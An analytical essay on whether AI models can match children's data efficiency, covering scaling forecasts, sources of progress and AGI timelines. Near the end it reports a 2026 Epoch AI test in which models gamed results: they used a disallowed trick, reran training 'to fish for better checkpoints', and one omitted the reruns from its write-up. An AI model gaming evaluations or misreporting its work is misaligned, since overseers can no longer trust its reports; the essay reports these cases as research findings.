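Mathematics is an even harder case for the view that models only pass on knowledge, because a model cannot pass on a proof that does not yet exist. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about problems that are hard to solve even approximately. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considered the central construction completely new.

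The claim that models imitate and cannot innovate is no longer generally true. AI proofs do rely on earlier human work. When OpenAI's system proved part of a famous problem about quantum Yang–Mills theory, a committee of outside experts complained that the company had not properly credited the work behind the proof. But human mathematicians also build on earlier work, and we still call their proofs discoveries.

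The proofs do not show that a machine can decide what is worth investigating, as a child does, so a narrower form of the objection still holds. Mathematicians had already chosen the problems, and the standard of success was fixed because a proof is either valid or not. A toddler who clips clothespins to the cat has chosen both the question and what would count as an interesting answer. Nor do the proofs show that a machine can learn from as little as a child does, because the systems that produced them had first been trained on a large part of the mathematical literature.

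### Practice at combining words

Lake and colleagues asked for machines that combine familiar parts into new ideas, an ability called compositionality. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn had already used this ability as an argument against neural networks in 1988. Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs". Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that nothing in a network's design guarantees this, so networks are poor models of the mind.

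Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni answered with an experiment in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They taught 25 people a tiny language in which words stood for coloured circles or for ways of arranging them. For example, if "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means "three times", then "dax fep" means three red circles. After 14 examples, the participants interpreted new combinations correctly about 81% of the time.

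The network was an ordinary transformer with about 1.4 million parameters, which is small by current standards. It was trained on 100,000 small languages of this kind, each with different meanings and rules that it had to work out from a few examples. It got about 82% right on the language people had learned, and it made similar mistakes to theirs, such as assuming that every word stands for exactly one circle. However, Lake and Baroni had included mistakes like these in its training answers, so the resemblance shows that a network can acquire human habits but not that it develops them unprompted. The method also failed when a task required longer answers than any in the training.

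For decades, psychologists took people's ability to combine ideas, produce new ones and learn from few examples as evidence that the mind works with rules and symbols. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that modern networks do these things too, so the evidence no longer favours symbols over networks. For example, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training text had. Two of the authors know the opposing view from their own work, since Lake helped write the 2016 case for compositional machines and Griffiths co-authored the blicket study with preschoolers.

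Griffiths and colleagues argue that models need more data than children because models start training without human-like inductive biases. Pretraining then gives the model different biases, which help it learn new tasks quickly. A trained network therefore learns very differently from an untrained one, as a three-year-old does from a newborn. Griffiths and colleagues also acknowledge that a capital letter or a misspelling can still change a model's answer unexpectedly, and that people reason inconsistently too.

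The training task can matter as much as the data. Some networks learn the wrong, linear rule for turning statements into questions. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, cite a 2025 study by Ahuja and colleagues in which networks learned the correct rule from the same sentences when given a different, more realistic training task. They also object to the inference that a system trained on strings of words can represent only strings, since children learn language from sound and nobody concludes that they know only about sounds.

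Lake and Baroni's result supports Branwen's idea that models learn general skills from many tasks more than it supports his emphasis on scale. Varied practice produced the skill, as he would predict, but he expected this to take a huge network and a huge corpus. Lake and Baroni used a standard network with only 1.4 million parameters and no built-in rules for combining words. Scale may still be the easiest way to get varied practice without designing it, and Griffiths and colleagues count scale as one source of large models' compositional abilities.

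Proponents of the developmental argument can therefore still claim that children's quick learning comes from something other than size, but not that a network can't acquire a similar ability through training. They can still point out how much training this takes, since Lake and Baroni's network practised on 100,000 languages to learn how to combine words in a new one.

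## What the two views predicted and what has happened since 2020

Dated predictions are a better test of either view than later explanations, which are easy to fit to known results. Supporters of scale made more dated predictions because they could extrapolate from scaling curves.

### Extending GPT-3's curves

Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, took the scores of the eight models in the GPT-3 paper and estimated how quickly larger ones would improve. The small models had trained on far more text for their size, so a chart of scores against parameters would have flattered them and understated the benefit of growth. Finnveden plotted scores against loss instead, and put every test on the same scale:

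normalised score = (score − score from guessing) ÷ (best possible score − score from guessing)

If guessing gives 25% and the best possible score is 95%, a score of 60% counts as 0.5.

He sorted the tests into 11 categories, such as translation and reading comprehension, and gave each category equal weight. Most of them improved at similar rates. The exceptions were arithmetic, the scrambled-letter puzzles and ANLI, which barely moved until the largest models. Finnveden drew straight lines and S-shaped curves through the points, then used an early scaling law from OpenAI to work out what a model would need to reach a given loss L:

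parameters ≈ 1.35 × 10¹⁴ ÷ L^13.2

tokens ≈ 4.24 × 10¹³ ÷ L^9.71

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Under these formulas, cutting the loss by a tenth takes about four times the parameters, nearly three times the text and eleven times the computation.

He concluded that near-perfect scores would take at least 1,000 times more computation, and that 100,000 to a million times more would probably be enough. Training runs in that higher range would have cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices. He expected better software and cheaper hardware to bring the cost down to $1 billion to $10 billion within about ten years.

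The method assumes that two models with the same loss will do about equally well on tests, whatever their sizes. But Xie and colleagues found that larger models learned better from prompts than smaller ones with the same loss. Finnveden expected such deviations to average out over many tests.

Finnveden (2023) added newer models to the charts. Google's largest PaLM model roughly continued the trend. GPT-4 was a harder test because, by an outside estimate, it used about 64 times as much computation as GPT-3. OpenAI had reported results on only four of the relevant benchmarks, and GPT-4's average on those four fell on the curve. Finnveden had expected it to do slightly better because of its fine-tuning and newer methods. By then he had also switched to the Chinchilla law, which predicts faster progress for the same computation, so GPT-4's results confirmed a revised version of his forecast.

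The four benchmarks were already close to their maximum. In 2020 Finnveden said he would be somewhat surprised if a hundredfold increase in computation brought near-perfect scores on the whole set, so his original estimate may have been too cautious. Developers have mostly stopped reporting scores on these tests, so the exact date is hard to check. The leading models of late 2026 prove open conjectures and work out the rules of unfamiliar games, tasks much harder than any in GPT-3's benchmarks.

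Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, tested the same kind of forecast on a larger scale in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), using models of 36 sizes and 11 designs. The researchers hid the results of the models with the most computation, fitted an S-shaped curve to the rest, and compared its predictions with the hidden results. For average scores on large collections of tasks, the predictions were off by about 6 percentage points when the hidden models had ten times the computation. Scores on single tasks were less predictable. The error was below 10% for more than half of the tasks but much larger for some, and steep rises were hard to predict from models that still scored badly.

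Branwen made looser predictions in 2022. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he expected PaLM to remain the largest dense model (one that uses all its parameters on every token). He thought later models of that size would gain new abilities from more thorough training. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest dense models since then with a published size, is smaller than PaLM. He also suggested that automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden improvement, and the proofs of 2026 bear this out. About six months before ChatGPT came out, he thought large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly, which he later called his worst mistake.

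### Flat curves and the case for fine-tuning

The blogger nostalgebraist, who had called the GPT-3 paper disappointing, looked at the tests one by one. On many of them, including WiC, ANLI and most of the reading tests, he thought the few-shot curve had nearly flattened by 175 billion parameters, well short of the scores that fine-tuned models had reached. Further growth seemed to him unlikely to close the gap. He admired these models and thought even GPT-2 understood a great deal, but he considered a few examples in a prompt a poor way to get at that knowledge and believed fine-tuning would always work better.

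A commenter replied that several other tests had jumped at the largest sizes, so the flat ones might jump later. The jumps looked like noise to nostalgebraist. Each curve had only eight points, which left a lot of room for disagreement. *Predictions for GPT-N*, another 2020 reading of the same charts, described about half the tests as levelling off. It listed MultiRC, a reading test, among those still rising steadily, while nostalgebraist thought MultiRC was flat.

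The table compares these readings with what happened. In the table, ARC means a school science test from the research institute AI2, not Chollet's puzzles.

| Test | nostalgebraist, 2020 | *Predictions for GPT-N*, 2020 | GPT-4 against Finnveden's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | Encouraging | Rising steadily | Higher |
| HellaSwag (how a scene continues) | Encouraging | Levelling off | As expected |
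| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | Encouraging | Unclear | Lower |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | Probably flat | Unclear | Lower |
| WiC (same or different meaning) | Flat | Levelling off | No result |

No view was right about every test. The prediction that HellaSwag scores would level off was wrong, but results on DROP slightly support nostalgebraist's pessimism about reading tests.

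WiC was his clearest case. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, while the best fine-tuned system of the time scored 76.1%. For a while he seemed to be right. DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained on nearly five times as much text as GPT-3, also scored close to chance, although the much larger PaLM scored above it.

*WiC is Not WSD* (Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) tested newer open models on 1,185 new sentence pairs, because the original test is widely available online and models may have memorised it. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters got 75.1% right from a plain instruction. The items are different, so this score can't be compared exactly with the old record, but the gap to fine-tuning has clearly shrunk a great deal. Parameter count can't be the reason, because this model is less than half the size of GPT-3. It had trained on about 50 times as much text and had also been instruction-tuned.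 Like GPT-3, it reads from left to right, which counts against Brown and colleagues' suggestion that reading direction was the main obstacle.

Part of the trouble was that WiC doesn't specify how fine a difference in meaning should count. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, two sentences use "club" for an organised group. The human label is "same meaning", but the model distinguished a social club from a body that makes administrative decisions. When the researchers listed the possible dictionary meanings, Llama's score rose to 80.4%. Asking models to explain their reasoning first lowered the average score slightly, apparently because the reasoning led them to draw distinctions that the annotators had ignored. A flat curve can therefore reflect an unclear question as well as a limit on what models can learn.

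The broader claim, that fine-tuning would always be preferable, is harder to judge. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two methods on invented formal languages. Fine-tuning did better when the test strings came from the same language as the training examples, so a developer with one narrow task and plenty of data may still prefer it. But few-shot and zero-shot prompting are now more common, since most people use a general model by prompting it and never fine-tune anything.

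Their success depended partly on fine-tuning, though. nostalgebraist thought that transformers would need a more effective way than examples alone to draw out what they had learned. Instruction tuning fits that description well, but developers do it once, for instructions in general, whereas he had in mind a separate dataset for each task.

### Predictions from developmental psychology

Developmental researchers have published far fewer predictions that can be tested against what has happened since 2020. In 2016, Lake and colleagues listed the ingredients they thought a machine needed, but they didn't predict what score a machine without them would fail to reach, or by what date. In their 2025 framework, Rowland and colleagues don't predict which tasks a text-trained model will still be unable to do in five years, and Frank leaves open what explains the data gap in a 2023 article.

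Developmental theories are about children, so it isn't necessarily a fault that they don't predict how language models will progress. But it means that the success of large models refutes less of the developmental literature than people sometimes suppose, and that the models' remaining weaknesses do little to confirm it.

The closest thing to a forecast came in 2023, when *Comparing Machines and Children* suggested that working out the blicket machine might require exploring the real world, and not just language. GPT-5 has since done better than adults at this task without ever handling an object. OpenAI trained it on images and with reinforcement learning as well as on text, so whether language alone is enough remains an open question. The claim about exploring the real world looks wrong, at least for a machine this simple.

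### Where the improvement came from

Prompted models have become much better at new tasks. But developers changed almost everything at once between GPT-3 and the models of 2026, so the improvement can't all be attributed to model size.

To compare such different changes, researchers convert them into computation. If a new method reaches the same result with a tenth of the training computation, it has a gain of 10:

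gain = computation needed with the old method ÷ computation needed with the new one

Some of the improvement came from larger training runs, with no change of method. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 116 times as much computation as training GPT-3. It had 2.3 times as many parameters and was trained on 50 times as many tokens, so most of the increase in scale came from more text.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the effect of better text from the effect of better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users linked to and voted for. The 2025 text came from much larger sweeps of the web,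 from which a trained filter picked the useful pages. Over the six years, better text gave a gain of 12.0 and better models gave a gain of 3.7.

If the two gains multiplied, the total gain would be about 44-fold. When Patel and Han changed both together, they measured a 1.57-fold gain per year, which compounds to only about 15-fold. The two kinds of improvement therefore seem to overlap, although their separate effects statistically accounted for most of the variation in test scores.

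The largest runs in this experiment used 10¹⁹ operations, about 30,000 times fewer than GPT-3. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have room to absorb a lot of mediocre text. They also think better model designs helped mainly by preventing failures that would have made huge training runs impossible. These failures don't occur in small runs, so measuring efficiency at small scale misses this benefit.

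Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give a quite different account in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and found that most made little difference. They also estimated that the total gain from 2012 to 2023 was about 3,360-fold for a large training run. Replacing an older recurrent network with the transformer and adopting the better balance between parameters and text that the Chinchilla law recommends together accounted for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. The gain from the transformer grew with the size of the training run, so developers with the most computation benefited most.

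However, the transformer dates from 2017 and GPT-3 already used it, so only the rebalancing, with a gain of about 3.7, counts for the years since 2020. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test different collections of text, and their rough estimate that better data gave a gain of at most 3 comes from other research. Their models had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the figures for large runs are extrapolated very far.

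Neither study covers what developers do after pretraining. The table sets the available estimates side by side.

| Change | Estimated gain | Main weakness of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs, GPT-3 to Llama 3.1 405B | 116 | Counts computation spent, not improvement |
| Better text, 2019–2025 | 12 | Very small models |
| Better model recipes, 2019–2025 | 3.7 | Very small models |
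| Better balance of parameters and text | 3.7 | Calculated from scaling laws |
| Reasoning before answering | about 10 | Ignores the higher cost of each answer |
| Instruction tuning | No estimate | |
| Reinforcement learning on its own | No estimate | |
| Examples written by experts | No estimate | |

The figures can't be multiplied together, because they cover different periods and partly measure the same thing. The estimate for reasoning, which Gundlach and colleagues cite from Epoch AI, compares reasoning models with conventional ones. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, so the estimate includes the effects of both that training and extra thinking time.

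The last rows are empty because, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains, companies publish too little about the computation they use after pretraining to work out a trend. Its one suggestive comparison is between GPT-3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model from 2025 that took about as much training computation but scored far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Epoch AI estimates from this that methods improved by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. Over five years that would be a gain of roughly 30 to 3,000 times, well above the 15 times that Patel and Han measured for pretraining alone. Small, well-trained models can evidently do what once took a large one, and much of the difference must come from something Patel and Han's experiment left out.

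### The case that data did most of the work

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel goes further than his experiment with Han and argues that AI has improved mainly because developers added more and better data, and used computation to produce it. He includes reinforcement learning as a way of making good training text. A model tries a problem many times, a checking program picks out the attempts that worked, and the model trains on those.

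Patel also points to how quickly competitors catch up. Models with public weights have trailed the best private ones by only about four months, according to an estimate he cites. A rival can collect a model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but can't see its developer's methods. Patel reasons that if secret methods were responsible for most of the progress, catching up should take longer. This is some evidence for his view, but the gap in test scores may understate the gap in ability, and researchers take methods with them when they change jobs.

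Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI notes that the data company Surge AI had more than $1 billion in revenue in 2025, and that models improved over the following months without much growth in training computation. The spending shows that developers believe the data is useful, but it doesn't measure how much each example helped.

The obvious reply is that the later methods needed a good pretrained model to work on. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt. The chance that it succeeds at least once in n attempts is

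1 − (1 − p)^n

With 1,000 attempts, a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries has a 63% chance of producing a correct solution to learn from. A model that succeeds once in a million tries has a 0.1% chance, so it will usually learn nothing. A modest improvement in pretraining can therefore determine whether reinforcement learning works. Beren Millidge, who also thinks data explains most progress, makes this point in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Reinforcement learning took off partly because language models had become good enough to earn some reward from the start. Patel accepts this too, and says it is why developers need so many examples from human experts, which raise the success rate in fields where the model would otherwise almost never succeed.

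The success of small models doesn't settle the matter either, because many of them learned from larger ones. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the larger model it imitated, with about 3% of the training computation. That 3% excludes the computation needed to train the larger model first.

If reinforcement learning fails without a strong pretrained model, and the pretrained model can't solve the hardest problems without reinforcement learning, then each was necessary for the whole improvement, and it makes little sense to divide the credit into shares that add up to 100%. Patel's claim is well supported for the efficiency of small pretraining runs. It is plausible for leading models, but nobody outside the companies that build them has the figures to test it.

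### What each view got right

The capacity thesis always included more text and computation along with more parameters, so developers' choice to add mostly text is consistent with it. Its supporters were right that average scores would keep rising with computation at a fairly predictable rate, and that one model could handle many different tasks from a prompt. They didn't originally argue that filtered text, expert examples and reinforcement learning would be necessary, although Brown and colleagues did expect prediction alone to reach a limit. Results on the first ARC puzzles suggest that Brown and colleagues were right, since four years of larger pretraining runs hardly raised scores before developers changed the method.

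Some critics were wrong to believe that few-shot learning would stall far below fine-tuning on ordinary language tests, and to suspect that a model would have to explore the physical world before it could work out the rule of a new device. But the other-means thesis doesn't depend on either claim, and the data gap remains.

Two experiments that nobody has run would tell us more than anything since 2020. The first would train a model with GPT-3's design on ordinary web text, using a thousand times the computation, and test it with only examples in the prompt. This would isolate the effect of scale, but no company has a reason to pay for it when better methods are available. The second, which Branwen proposed, would train a very large network on only about 100 million words and test whether it can learn new tasks as generally as a twelve-year-old.

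## What the dispute implies for forecasts of AI

Children need far less language than models do, and even unlimited parameters would cut a model's data needs only about sevenfold. People who accept both points still disagree about when machines will be able to learn and do nearly everything people can, a capability usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). The data gap describes how models learn today, so using it to predict a date also requires an assumption about what researchers, or machines, will discover next.

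### AGI as a distant prospect

Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks the gap shows that AGI is far away. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires learning quickly from very little new data, so a large collection of slowly acquired skills doesn't count. Its main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II by imitating human games and then playing against itself for 60,000 years of game time, by Bouchard's count. A person who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have only 23 years of practice, about 2,600 times less. The LessWrong essay on the data gap puts AlphaStar's self-play at 13,300 years, which would lower the ratio to about 580.

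Bouchard doubts that more data can make up for models needing so many examples to learn. Little data exists for many skills, such as psychotherapy, where privacy prevents most recording. Most work also keeps changing, and a model with fixed weights can't keep up if it needs thousands of new examples each time. Bouchard therefore put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000.

The forecast assumes that nobody will find the missing mechanism soon. But in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (2025), Bouchard also calls data efficiency a problem in basic science and says nobody can tell whether AGI is 30 or 120 years away. If we understand so little about how the discovery will happen, it is hard to be more than 99.9% sure that it won't happen within seven years. Wellesley College's *AI Learning Efficiency* concludes more cautiously from the same gap in data efficiency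 that AGI needs more fundamental breakthroughs first.

Bouchard also argued that language models had never produced a correct and novel idea in any field. That argument no longer holds after the mathematical proofs of 2026, but the proofs do not resolve the main objection about learning from little data.

### A better algorithm on modest hardware

Steven Byrnes also thinks that current methods lack something fundamental, but he draws a much more alarming conclusion. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that a small team could build a superintelligence with very little computation. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI, and even train it from scratch. In a comment on the LessWrong essay, he called his view and Bouchard's "very compatible", since both expect a new kind of algorithm. Bouchard emphasises how long the search for it may take, while Byrnes emphasises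 how little hardware anyone would need once it is found.

Byrnes's premise is that the child's efficiency comes from an algorithm that people can understand and that ordinary chips can run cheaply. He says he bases this more on his estimate of how much computation the brain does than on the data gap. A natural objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that could have come years earlier, though he cites wheeled suitcases as an exception.

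### The lifetime anchor

Ajeya Cotra turned the comparison with a brain into a number in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report written at the foundation Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, or AI with world-changing effects. As Epoch AI explains in a summary, Cotra treated the brain as proof that a certain amount of computation can train a general intelligence, then considered six ways of measuring that amount. One of them, the lifetime anchor, counts what a single brain does between birth and adulthood:

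10¹⁵ operations a second × 10⁹ seconds (about 30 years) = 10²⁴ operations

That much computation would have cost about $10 million in 2019. The evolution anchor, another of the six, also includes the computation done by the nervous systems of all our ancestors, for a total of about 10⁴¹ operations. The choice between these two anchors therefore changes the estimate by 17 orders of magnitude.

The lifetime figure covers the computation in one childhood, so it applies only to a learner that gets as much from one childhood as a child does. A model that needs a thousand times as much experience, and does the same amount of computation on each piece, needs 10²⁷ operations. Cotra multiplied the estimate by a range of factors centred on 1,000, partly because current models need so much data and partly because human inventions are often less efficient than their biological counterparts. She gave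 the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5% in her forecast. One reason was that it implied someone could have trained a transformative AI years earlier.

Actual training runs show why the raw figure for a childhood's computation is misleading. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, a third of that figure. According to a textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, Google's PaLM took 2.5 × 10²⁴, two and a half times the figure, yet neither model learned like a child. Patel's rough figures for the strongest current models, 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens, would put their training at up to 3 × 10²⁷ operations, already above the middle of Cotra's adjusted range. The learning method must matter as well as the amount of computation.

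Byrnes replies in *Brain-inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor* (2021) that the anchor would be apt if researchers discovered how the brain learns. An algorithm like the brain's should need about as much data as a brain does, so forecasters would have no reason to add a factor for poor data efficiency. It also wouldn't be strange that nobody had trained such a system already, since nobody can run an algorithm they don't know. Byrnes even expects the factor to fall below one, because a programmer can sometimes replace a circuit of neurons with something simpler. For example, one line of code that calculates a sine wave could replace 30 neurons that keep a steady rhythm.

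On these assumptions, Byrnes gives at least a 25% chance that industrial-scale systems would follow within ten years of the discovery, with training costs below $10 million. He bases this partly on the roughly seven years between the first widely noticed success of deep learning in 2012 and GPT-2 in 2019. He leaves open whether ten copies of a system could study different subjects at once and then combine what they had learned, which would greatly shorten the training. But he doesn't argue in that essay that the assumptions are true, and we can't use the lifetime anchor to predict when someone will make the discovery.

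### More computation in place of data

The LessWrong essay accepts that children learn from less data but rejects the inference that there must be an undiscovered algorithm that needs little computation. Most known ways to save data use extra computation instead. For instance, a program can learn a model of its environment and then practise inside it. Dreamer 4, a system from 2025, learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the game during training. It did better than earlier systems that used 100 times as much data, but it had to generate and learn from a large amount of simulated play.

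If human-like efficiency requires this kind of practice across the whole range of human skills, training an AGI would take at least a thousand times more computation than the best gaming card can supply. According to the essay, governments would therefore probably retain some control over AI through the supply of chips. Their control over running a finished model is less certain, because the model might fit on a single card.

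The premise is that future methods will make the same trade between data and computation as present ones, but the essay itself describes an exception. Researchers first trained a model on 160 million tokens of artificial grid patterns, each produced by a different simple rule. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast, which saved both data and computation. That gain is tiny compared with a gap of many thousandfold, but it shows that the trade isn't unavoidable. The essay gives good reasons to doubt that today's methods lead to a brain on a gaming card, but those reasons don't rule out a different kind of method.

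### Spreading the cost of training

For a lot of paid work, the data gap may not matter much. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel points out that a person who had to read every public code repository before writing a program would never be worth training. A company can afford to train a model this way because it can spread the cost over "billions of sessions". Accountants call this amortisation:

cost per task = training cost ÷ number of tasks + cost of doing one task

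Suppose, using invented numbers, that training a person costs $50,000 and lasts for a career of 50,000 tasks, each of which costs $30 in wages. Suppose also that training a model to do the same work costs $5 billion, 100,000 times as much, and that running it then costs 50 cents per task.

| Worker | Tasks | Training cost per task | Cost of doing one task | Total per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 50,000 | $1 | $30 | $31 |
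| Model, common work | 10 billion | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1 |
| Model, rare work | 100,000 | $50,000 | $0.50 | about $50,000 |

The model becomes cheaper than the person after about 164 million tasks. If a better learning method cut its training cost to $5 million, that number would fall to 164,000. Data efficiency therefore matters most for uncommon work, and for work that changes before a model has done enough of it to recover its training cost.

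This argument assumes that many workplaces need nearly the same thing. Bouchard thinks almost every occupation involves constant change. Patel thinks the amount of change varies by job, and that even software engineers often face problems unlike any in the training data. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in June 2026, largely because AI makes them more useful. Models can also adapt within a prompt, which lets them do some unusual work without the cost of further training.

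### Whether slow learners can invent a faster method

According to Patel, AI companies plan to handle the remaining work by automating AI research and having the automated researchers solve the efficiency problem. Bouchard says AGI cannot invent itself, because people would first have to build a system that can invent things. The proofs of 2026 weaken that objection, but researchers can seldom test a new idea in AI as conclusively as a proof checker can test a proof.

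*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, makes the most detailed case that the plan could work. Forethought expects AI to match human researchers overall while still needing more data than they do, because its speed, knowledge and many parallel copies will compensate. These AI systems could then look for a better learning algorithm using only digital tasks. The algorithm behind DeepMind's AlphaZero could learn either chess or Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. A new algorithm might likewise carry over from code and mathematics to ordinary jobs, and companies could collect the data for those jobs fairly quickly. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience.

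Forethought also identifies a difficulty it calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the transformer partly because people have written many tutorials, discussions and programs about it. An AI that invents a replacement will have no such material to learn from, and if it needs a lot of data to learn, it may be bad at using its own invention. Forethought expects this and other data shortages to slow progress by at most about a factor of two once AI can do the research. That estimate assumes the tax stays roughly the same for each new method, but the tax could rise if later ideas are harder to learn without human explanations. Forethought accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay the first step, automating AI research, because few records show how good researchers choose which experiments to run.

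*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested part of that step in October 2026. The researchers picked Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had encountered SDPO in training. The researchers gave each model a strong existing training method and 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time, with no internet access. Each model had to invent a better method, implement it, run the experiments and write up the results.

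Judged generously, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it made training much slower, and some of the gain came from a trick that the task did not allow. After correcting for both, Owen and Bye credit it with 15%, and say the improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol left the reruns out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing.

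Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, which made the task much easier. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, while Fable 5.1 tried to build it but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, and Fable 5 didn't either when the researchers gave it the paper. So the models struggled with careful experimental work as well as with new ideas.

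This is fairly strong evidence that mid-2026 models could not reliably do such research alone, but weaker evidence about the next few years. The test used a single invention, which Epoch AI chose because it had worked, and most human attempts at a new training method fail too. In a similar test by the AI company Prime Intellect, models differed widely in how well they improved a training recipe, but none produced a fundamentally new method.

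Models do better at routine research. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes how Sol further trained another model from a fairly vague request, and reports Anthropic's view that Claude can handle incremental work between major changes of method. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026), a system wrote a paper that passed the first round of review at a workshop with a 70% acceptance rate. But a method that closes most of the data gap would be a major change of method. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also warns that agents may solve textbook training problems but be unable to improve the highly optimised methods that leading companies use.

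### Observations that would favour each forecast

| Forecast | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is far off | In the early 2030s, models still need thousands of times more practice than people to learn a new skill | A model learns unfamiliar jobs over several months from about as much experience as a person gets |
| A cheap algorithm awaits discovery | A small team matches a leading model with a tiny fraction of its data and computation | Each large saving in data keeps requiring more computation |
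| Closing the gap takes more computation | Models learn from fewer examples by spending much longer simulating and reviewing each one | The data and computation needed for the same ability both fall a thousandfold |
| The gap matters little for common work | Models take over widespread tasks while still learning inefficiently | Models fail at common jobs because each workplace is too different |
| AI will solve the problem itself | Models invent training methods as good as new human ones, and their successors need much less data | Models keep recombining known methods and misreporting weak results |

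Epoch AI plans to repeat its experiment with other inventions, which will help test the last forecast. It also has a benchmark, based on a complex board game, that measures whether a model improves with practice. In July, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models struggled to learn from experience on it. Companies' deadlines provide another check. OpenAI says it met its goal of an automated "research intern" in September and aims for a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, as 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) reports in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, a Chinese article on self-improving AI.

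Higher scores on existing tests would do little to separate these forecasts unless developers also published how much data and computation went into them.
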